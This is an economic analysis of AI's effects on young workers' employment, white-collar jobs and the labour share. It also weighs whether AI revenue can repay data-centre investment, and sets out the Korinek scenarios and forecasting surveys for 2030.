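Higher interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. They are a plausible cause because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. But construction, which suffers most when borrowing is expensive, has little exposure to AI. Allowing for interest rates hardly changes the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of interest-rate effects is imperfect, because it comes from data before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods. In a 2026 Census Bureau paper cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker used another method and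 also found that interest rates played a limited role.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains only part of the fall. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and has since dropped by about 30. The first 13 points of the drop brought exposed occupations back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. This data shows the same, so the measured fall depends on the starting date.

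Changes in tax rules are a third possible cause of the gap. Until 2022, a software firm could deduct its programmers' salaries from its profits immediately. Then it had to spread the deduction over several years, so a firm with $1 million in sales and $1 million in programmers' salaries could owe tax on about $900,000 of profit that it had not made. This gave firms a reason to hire fewer programmers. But the gap is much the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. In July 2025, Congress also restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, and the gap has kept widening since.

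Education is the explanation that holds up best, since comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap. This could mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI could also be hurting them because it does the kind of work they learned at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that something besides schooling contributes to it.

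Researchers still dispute how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weaker hiring of beginners. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with payroll records and found that AI exposure still mattered.

The 19% figure probably overstates the effect on the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, against 13 in the payroll records. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Some young people who would once have worked at a bank or software company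 may now work for a hospital or local council. The Census Bureau also changed the survey's weighting in 2024, which accounts for part of the difference.

The Danish results are harder to attribute to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. Either something other than AI caused the decline, or firms that had not adopted AI were also hiring fewer beginners, perhaps because they expected to need fewer soon. There is some evidence of an AI effect in the United States, where the decline was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may also have more of the technology firms that over-hired.

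AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office occupations, but by less than the headline gap. Interest rates and tax rules explain little of the gap between exposed and other jobs, and the pandemic boom cannot explain why it is still widening. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change still to come.

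### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, gives a larger estimate. According to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, its November 2026 report with the group RAISE US, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if their number had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a gap of about 1.5 million. According to the report, the missing workers were never hired. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

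The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs is about 4.5% of the number expected, and it would result if growth since 2019 had been 0.7 percentage points a year below the old trend. White-collar employment growth could have slowed that much without AI, for instance because the working-age population grew more slowly.

The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the job losses in finance, information and business services from late 2022, and attributes them to streamlining and the correction of pandemic over-hiring as well as to automation. Few firms used AI then, so AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it.

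The report also found that, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the economy as a whole, the share was almost unchanged. This supports the payroll evidence on young workers, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so industries that over-hired beginners then would show a decline now even without AI. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the boom as possible causes. The 1.5 million is therefore best read as the size of the slowdown in office employment, of which AI caused an unknown part.

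### The fall in the labour share

Workers received 52.7% of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay rose by 0.7% after adjusting for consumer prices. If business prices rose at the same rate as consumer prices, that gap would lower the labour share by almost a percentage point in a year. Profit per unit of output at corporations outside finance rose by 18.7%.

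In theory, AI should reduce labour's share of income, because automation moves work from people to machines. But economists had already documented a decline in that share in the United States and other industrial countries by 2013, so AI cannot have started it. Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest that earlier kinds of automation contributed.

The payroll data give a rough upper limit on how much AI has lowered the labour share by reducing employment. If AI caused the whole employment gap among young workers, it removed at most 1.2% of jobs. Young people earn less than average, so the share of wages lost would be smaller. If output stayed the same, the labour share would fall by less than 0.6 percentage points over three and a half years. The gap in the government survey is smaller and would imply only a fraction of that effect.

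AI can also lower the labour share without displacing anyone, because most of what data centres earn goes to their owners and to the makers of their chips. Unusually fast growth in the information sector may have added about 0.4% to output over the year to mid-2026. If none of that went to workers, it would have lowered the labour share by about 0.2 percentage points.

AI may therefore explain a few tenths of a point of the fall in the labour share since 2022, but not most of its decades-long decline. The latest figure may also change. The Bureau had just raised its estimate of third-quarter output and lowered its estimate of second-quarter pay, and both revisions reduce the labour share. A persistent fall concentrated in the industries that use AI most would be much better evidence of AI's effect than one record low.

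## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

AI may have moved some income from workers to the owners of data centres, but those owners have so far spent much more on AI than customers have paid for it. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* puts direct AI revenue in 2025 at $40–60 billion and capital expenditure on AI at about $300 billion. Capital expenditure buys assets that last for years, here mainly data centres and chips, so a shortfall in one year proves little. But the chips have short lives, which limits how long their owners can wait for customers.

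### From chip sales to required revenue

In June 2024 the venture capitalist David Cahn estimated how much customers would have to pay for AI to make a year of data centre building worthwhile. The calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question* has three steps:

1. Start with Nvidia's data centre sales, scaled up to a year. Nvidia makes most AI chips, and Cahn's result implies sales of about $150 billion.
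2. Double this to $300 billion, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. Buildings, energy and backup generators make up the rest.
3. Double it again to $600 billion, because the company that sells AI to customers has to make money too. Cahn assumed that it keeps half of its revenue after paying for computing.

Cahn then assumed, generously, that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each bring in $10 billion a year from AI and that several other firms would bring in $5 billion each. That still left a gap of about $500 billion. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI at the time, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

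Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, explains that the $600 billion is the revenue that one year's spending must bring in over the whole life of the assets. If the chips last five years, that is $120 billion a year. Dubach, like many readers, takes the $600 billion to be the revenue the industry needs every year. This becomes correct only if the industry spends the same amount every year, because after five years it has five generations of chips in use, each having to bring in $120 billion a year.

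Cahn's total rose to $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026. Repaying all the spending since ChatGPT's release now requires roughly $3 trillion of lifetime revenue.

By 2025, companies were discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of electricity. In the 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, Cahn concluded that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. At the time, OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was about $12 billion, and Anthropic's was about $5 billion.

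AI's progress in 2026 has made part of Cahn's case out of date, namely the claims that new models were improving more slowly and that leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts for AGI. By July 2026 Cahn saw AI that writes code as a clearer way to earn back the spending and did not repeat the claim about AGI. The arithmetic still matters because the spending has also grown.

### Spending and revenue in late 2026

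*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from their filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
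| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because none of the five companies had published a forecast for that year. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Amazon builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026.

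The forecast for 2026 has held up. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four largest spenders (the same companies without Oracle) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. In late October they expected to spend $720–740 billion over the year.

Revenue has grown quickly too, though less evenly. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. This was four times the 2025 figure, but it had not risen in two months and was 20% lower than the company had hoped. OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding income from current subscriptions to projected income from customers' usage over a year, so the figure includes money that customers have not yet paid and drops if they start using its products less.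 The company's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion.

In July, Cahn repeated a rumour that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $60 billion. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion, because the two companies count sales through partners, such as cloud companies, differently. If a bank buys $100 worth of AI from a cloud company that keeps $30 and passes $70 to the developer, Anthropic would report revenue of $100 and OpenAI would report $70. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, an earlier figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI had counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does.

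The two companies' revenue comes to about $130 billion when counted in full. The full count is better for judging whether customers can repay the data centres, because the cloud company can use the $30 it keeps to pay for them. The smaller count is better for judging OpenAI, which never receives that $30.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before a share sale that raised $81 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) describes a thriving business that has made $441 billion of commitments, more than seven times the revenue rumoured in July. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still owe the cloud companies for computing.

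### The calculation with current figures

Cahn's method gives the revenue that one year's spending must bring in each year:

revenue needed per year = one year's spending × 2 ÷ years the chips last

Cahn puts the large cloud companies' spending on data centres in 2026 at about $750 billion. In *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) estimate $765 billion for the whole industry.

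Lee and Greenbaum estimate that AI chips last four to six years, compared with about 20 years for data centre buildings. Google depreciates its servers over six years. The calculation here uses five years for everything, which slightly overstates the annual cost of the buildings.

*Margin.* Spending is doubled because half of what customers pay goes on the AI company's other costs and its profit.

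The result is $750 billion × 2 ÷ 5, or $300 billion a year for five years. It would be $375 billion a year if the chips lasted four years and $250 billion if they lasted six.

Businesses buy AI largely to save people's time, so the world's total pay is a useful yardstick. A reader commenting on Cahn's 2025 essay estimates it at roughly $55 trillion a year, half of the world's output. The $300 billion is about 0.5% of that pay.

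Suppose AI saves a quarter of the time on a fifth of all tasks. That is 5% of working time, worth $2.75 trillion a year. This is an optimistic scenario for partial automation. Workplace experiments usually find productivity gains of 15% to 30%, which save 13% to 23% of the time. Acemoglu considers about a fifth of tasks exposed to AI, but he expects AI to pay for itself on fewer than a quarter of those.

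Customers will not pay more for AI than it saves them, and they will want to keep part of the saving to make up for the trouble of changing how they work. The last column of the table shows how much of the $2.75 trillion they would have to pay.

| Spending to repay | Revenue needed per year | Share of world pay | Share of the saving that sellers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 only ($750 billion) | $300 billion | 0.5% | 11% |
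| 2024 to 2027 ($2.45 trillion) | $980 billion | 1.8% | 36% |
| $750 billion every year | $1.5 trillion | 2.7% | 55% |
| $1.6 trillion every year | $3.2 trillion | 5.8% | 116% |

The last row uses the annual spending that Lee and Greenbaum's baseline reaches in 2031, which they derive from forecasts of Nvidia's sales.

Partial automation on this scale could repay what the companies will have built by the end of 2027 if sellers kept more than a third of the saving. It could repay spending of $750 billion a year, continued indefinitely, only if they kept more than half. It could not repay spending of $1.6 trillion a year even if they kept all of it.

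Repaying the investment does not require human-level AI. If AI saved half the time on a third of tasks, people would still do most of the work, but the saving would be about $9 trillion a year. Sellers would need to collect 35% of that saving to cover even the last row.

Cahn's conclusion about AGI was therefore too strong, at least for the smaller of the plans discussed in 2025. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions imply a cost of about $40 billion per gigawatt, including $22 billion for chips, $15 billion for buildings and $2.5 billion for power supply. At that price, 100 gigawatts would cost $4 trillion. Spreading that cost over ten years and doubling it for the margin gives a required revenue of $800 billion a year, or 29% of the $2.75 trillion saving. For 250 gigawatts the share would be 73%, which customers are unlikely to give up. Both shares would be higher if they included the cost of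 replacing chips that wear out during the decade.

### How soon the revenue has to arrive

By 2028 the chips from all four years in the table's second row should be in use, so the industry would need about $980 billion in revenue that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annual revenue of about $130 billion. Google, Microsoft and other companies also sell AI, but their accounts combine it with other products. To cover the whole amount by themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to increase their revenue more than sevenfold in about two years.

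Their revenue has already grown that fast once, from about $17 billion in 2025. Repeating that growth from a base of $130 billion is harder, and two months of flat revenue at OpenAI are a bad start.

The savings would also have to grow. If AI saved a quarter of the time on only the 4.6% of tasks in Acemoglu's forecast, the savings would total about $630 billion a year, and AI sellers would need to collect nearly half of that to repay the 2026 spending alone. If his ten-year forecast is right, investors will probably lose a great deal of money.

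AI companies also earn money unrelated to saving time at work, such as from advertising and from people who pay for a chatbot at home, which makes the revenue target easier to reach. Cheaper chips would lower the target. Nvidia keeps about 75% of the price of its data centre chips as gross profit, so if a $100 data centre contains $50 of chips, they cost Nvidia about $12.50 to make. A rival with the same production costs and a 50% margin could sell them for $25. The data centre would then cost $75, and the required revenue would fall by a quarter.

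*The amount that's been bet on AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation that includes a return for shareholders. By the end of 2027, the $2.45 trillion of purchases will be worth about $1.67 trillion. The equipment loses 25% of its value a year and shareholders expect a 15% return, so it must bring in 40% of $1.67 trillion, or about $670 billion a year. If sellers keep a third of what customers save, customers have to save $2 trillion a year, which is 24% of US pay for the work that AI could help with. The essay concludes that the cloud companies must believe AGI is close.

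The conclusion does not follow, because these companies sell to the whole world, and $2 trillion is only 3.6% of world pay. The essay also treats the spending for 2027 as committed, although it is largely an estimate. However, the calculation understates the savings needed, because the sellers' third has to cover electricity and staff as well as the return on the equipment. If those costs took a third of revenue, customers would have to save $3 trillion, or 5.5% of world pay, slightly more than in the example above.

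Wachter and Wachter also infer what companies expect from their spending. In their model, the spending planned up to 2027 makes sense if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. With no further jumps, this adds a cumulative 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. That is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 6.8% extra total factor productivity from partial automation, but in about half the time. The most extreme scenario, with further jumps, adds 58 points. But the spending is weaker evidence of what companies expect to earn if, as the Takshashila Institution argues, they spend for fear of falling behind one another.

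### Why users may gain more than investors

Customers who save $2.75 trillion will not necessarily pay $1 trillion for AI, because competition may push the price down. Cahn explained in 2024 that data centres are vulnerable to this because an hour of computing from one is much like an hour from another. By contrast, the owner of the only railway line between two cities can charge high fares, since nobody is likely to build a second one.

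Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to buy and house over its lifetime, and $1 an hour to run. The owner needs $4 an hour to break even. But if there are too many chips, the owner does better renting one out for $1.50 than leaving it idle, because the $3 is already spent. Rivals will keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1. Cahn compares this with airlines, which also have high fixed costs.

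Better chips make it harder to recover the money spent on older ones. In 2024, Nvidia announced a chip with 2.5 times the performance of the previous one for 25% more money. Each unit of computing therefore cost half as much, and anyone who had just bought the older chip faced rivals who could buy computing at half the price. Lee and Greenbaum give the example of a $50,000 chip whose owner spreads the cost over five years. If the chip becomes uneconomic after three, the owner can no longer recover the remaining $20,000.

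The companies that develop the models face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *The amount that's been bet on AI*, these cost about a twentieth as much as the best models and are about eight months behind them. A firm that needs routine letters drafted has little reason to pay twenty times as much. Open-weight models are less of a threat to the cloud companies, which can rent out the computers that run them, but customers who switch would have to use far more AI to spend as much as before.

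So far, cheap alternatives have not stopped the leading companies from growing. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold between Cahn's 2025 essay and the July rumour, which suggests that many customers will pay a lot for a better model. Anthropic's lead over the open-weight models is therefore valuable, but the company has to renew it every few months.

*The amount that's been bet on AI* also uses Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value they create, and infers that AI companies could never recover their money at that rate. This misreads Nordhaus, because the 2.2% is profit beyond a normal return on investment. Companies cover the cost of data centres from revenue before they make any such profit. If the industry has the right amount of capacity, investors can recover their money and earn a normal return even when competition holds extra profit to zero. They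 lose money when the industry has built too much.

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Overbuilding has happened before with technologies that turned out to be as important as their backers believed. Investors in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s were right that the internet would need it, but they lost their money, as some investors in Britain's railways had. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* notes that internet infrastructure, search engines and online shopping became central to the economy even though many internet companies of the period were wildly overpriced.

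Cahn accepts the comparison and expects falling prices for computing to help the startups that use it. On this view, a crash would harm investors but help nearly everyone else.

However, users of AI would inherit less than users of railways did. Track and cable remain useful for decades, so a new owner could buy them cheaply from a bankrupt company and keep running them. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the other 35% went on data centres. If the whole industry divides its spending the same way, nearly $500 billion of the $750 billion spent in 2026 will go on equipment that will be close to worthless by the early 2030s. The buildings may also become outdated early. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centres less than two years old may be unable to supply enough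 power and cooling for the newest chips.

### Debt, circular financing and the shortage of computing

For most of the boom, the largest companies paid for data centres out of their profits, but this is becoming harder. According to Fitzgerald, the combined free cash flow (the money left after capital expenditure) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

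Companies that run out of cash have to borrow. The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially solid companies. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Google alone has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and has another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that have not yet begun.

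Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that do not appear as debt in a company's accounts. Meta, for example, is putting up 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors are providing the rest. Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. Its accounts show much less than $41 billion of spending, but it will have to pay the rent even if demand for AI disappoints.

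In its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. The committee says that AI investment has supported world growth, but that nobody knows how much the investment will earn and that the demand for financing may be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

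Financing is circular when the seller supplies the buyer's money. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid for anything. This is an ordinary investment if customers turn up later, but otherwise the cloud company loses both its investment and its revenue from the developer.

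The cloud companies reply that they already have customers. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had grown by 48%, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Cahn had predicted such delays, along with faster adoption by users, in *AI in 2026*.

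The chip shortage is good evidence against an immediate glut. Cahn feared a glut too early. In 2024 he thought the shortage was almost over and that stockpiles would eventually cause a slump. Two years later, Lee and Greenbaum found that Nvidia's older chips were still renting for enough to suggest a useful life of five or six years or more.

But a shortage at today's prices does not show that customers will pay enough to cover the cost. Some of the demand comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of its chips, and OpenAI is losing more than $4 billion a month. New AI revenue may also replace old revenue. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day in October, even though its cloud business was booming, because growth in search advertising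 had slowed and investors feared that AI was replacing search.

The Bank of England worries that expected AI revenue could be revised down while the debts stay the same. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* argues that the big cloud companies' finances are strong and that the developers of speculative data centres are a greater danger. Wachter and Wachter think that even the largest companies risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow in line with their spending. Rents on older chips should give an early warning, because they would fall soon after supply overtook demand, well before a borrower missed a payment.

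## How the prospect of human-level AI changes the weighing of costs and benefits

Companies are building data centres without knowing whether AI will remain a useful tool or come to do most office work. Weighing AI's costs and benefits therefore means comparing several possible futures, and even a small chance of human-level AI can dominate the result because its effects would be so large.

### Three scenarios for 2030

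In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the US economy, called modest, substantial and extreme. Their model splits workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of the total) and all others, such as builders and electricians. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive work.

Korinek and his co-author Peter McCrory are economists at Anthropic, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Jones, another of the five co-authors, also works there, and Anthropic's institute published the paper. Anthropic gains when investors expect AI to be powerful, which is a reason to check the paper's inputs.

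| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can do or speed up | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each of them | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work that AI does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |

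The values in the first row range from the low end to near the high end of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, whose study also supplied Acemoglu's exposure figure. The other rows are mostly assumptions. Even in the extreme scenario, AI could do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030 and would actually do almost half, which falls short of human-level AI.

For total factor productivity (TFP), the model comes close to Acemoglu's method:

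TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks done with AI × gain on each task

The formula uses the logarithm of the gain, which is 0.30 for a gain of 35% and 0.80 for 123%. For the modest scenario, it gives 60% × 4% × 0.30, or 0.7%, by 2030, almost exactly what Acemoglu forecasts over ten years. For the extreme scenario, the formula gives about 14% and the full model gives 13.4%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more equipment.

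| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
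| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Electricians and nurses' aides do well in the extreme scenario because the economy needs more of their work and AI cannot do it. Laid-off office workers could move into those jobs, but the model assumes that switching is hard.

The model leaves out robots. It also leaves out some of the ways automated research could speed up further automation, so it cannot produce runaway growth. If AI does become that capable, both omissions make the model understate the effects in the extreme scenario. It also omits recessions, financial crises, political opposition and catastrophic risks, which would make the outcomes worse.

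Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about its range of scenarios. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### An expected-value example

An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so the weights below are illustrative.

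| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Expected GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Contribution to the gain | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 6.7% |
| Weights after moving ten points | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Contribution to the gain | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9.8% |

With the first set of weights, the most likely outcome is a gain of 1.6%, but the expected gain is four times that, and almost half of it comes from the extreme scenario, which has a 10% chance. Moving ten points of probability from the modest scenario to the extreme one adds about three percentage points to the expected gain. Nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance with much confidence, so two careful people could easily differ by this much.

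The same weights give very different results for workers and for owners of capital.

| Expected result in 2030, compared with no AI | Extreme at 10% | Extreme at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +6.7% | +9.8% |
| Income from capital | +15.7% | +23.5% |
| Total pay of all workers | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 4.9% | 5.7% |

Doubling the chance of the extreme scenario raises expected GDP by nearly half but leaves expected pay almost unchanged. Workers as a group earn only 0.5% more in that scenario than they would without AI, because labour's share of income falls enough to offset nearly all the growth in output. An American who owns no shares would gain little from a higher chance of human-level AI unless the government redistributed some of the proceeds.

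### What economists, forecasters and the public expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate track records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for these differences.

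On average, economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and a 14% chance to rapid progress alone. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and just as cheaply and reliably, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
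|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

If AI progress is rapid, economists' forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 will be 25% larger than in their overall forecast. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI adds 32% to the economy by 2030 without robots.

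Much of the difference comes from assumptions about adoption. Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 people use AI for 60% of the tasks it can do, while Karger and colleagues described only what AI could do and left adoption to the forecasters. Economists attributed their low forecasts mainly to slow adoption, but also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from certain, though, and their combined forecasts give a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s exceeds 8.4% if progress is rapid.

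The experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Jones and Tonetti's question about weak links therefore matters more to these forecasts than the date of human-level AI.

The public's beliefs about AI imply faster economic growth than people forecast when asked directly. In August 2026, a survey for Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. In the model, the typical person's answers imply GDP growth of 5.3% by 2030, about twice the public's direct forecast in the other survey. The surveys asked different people about slightly different years, but the gap is large. People may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP, or they may expect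 obstacles that the model omits.

They also disagree with one another. About 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% say that it never will.

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.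 Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The scores are therefore a good reason to raise the probability of very capable AI, but much weaker evidence for growth of 15%.

Timelines still differ widely. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, though Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay these events further.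 Both work for the group that publishes the scenario. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave only a 14% chance to AI roughly as capable as the scenario describes by 2030.

### Why small effects today fit both a modest and an extreme future

The three scenarios start from the same place. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of US tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. With a gain of 35% to 57% on each, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.3% so far, which agrees with other estimates of a few tenths of a percent. An economist could not tell from this figure alone which scenario the country was in.

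The scenarios differ in how fast the 1.4% grows. The table shows what their formulas imply for the end of 2027.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Share at the end of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Share at the start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Effect on TFP by the end of 2027 | +0.4% | +0.9% | +2.7% |

In the extreme scenario, the share doubles about every nine or ten months. By the end of 2027, this would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which should be visible even in a noisy statistic. The substantial scenario would add only about 0.4 points a year, less than the drop in TFP growth between 2024 and 2025. National figures probably won't distinguish the substantial scenario from the modest one before 2028.

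Measures of AI use should distinguish the scenarios sooner, but the starting point is uncertain. Todd cites an estimate that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI help at the end of 2025. That is four times the estimate of Korinek and colleagues, who count lighter uses only partly or not at all. If 5.7% were the right figure, the United States would already have passed the modest scenario's level for 2030. The rate of change in any one measure is more informative than its level.

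The share of work each firm does with AI and the share of tasks people hand over completely are better guides than the number of firms using AI. About half of the conversations on Claude's own site look like delegation of a whole task, as does about three-quarters of the use by other companies' software. A rise in that share towards nine-tenths everywhere would point to the extreme scenario.

Other signs would appear in the job market. Pay for electricians and carers would rise well above pay for accountants and managers, and laid-off office workers would take longer than the usual three months or so to find work. So far firms have mainly hired fewer beginners, and large layoffs of experienced office workers would be a much stronger sign.

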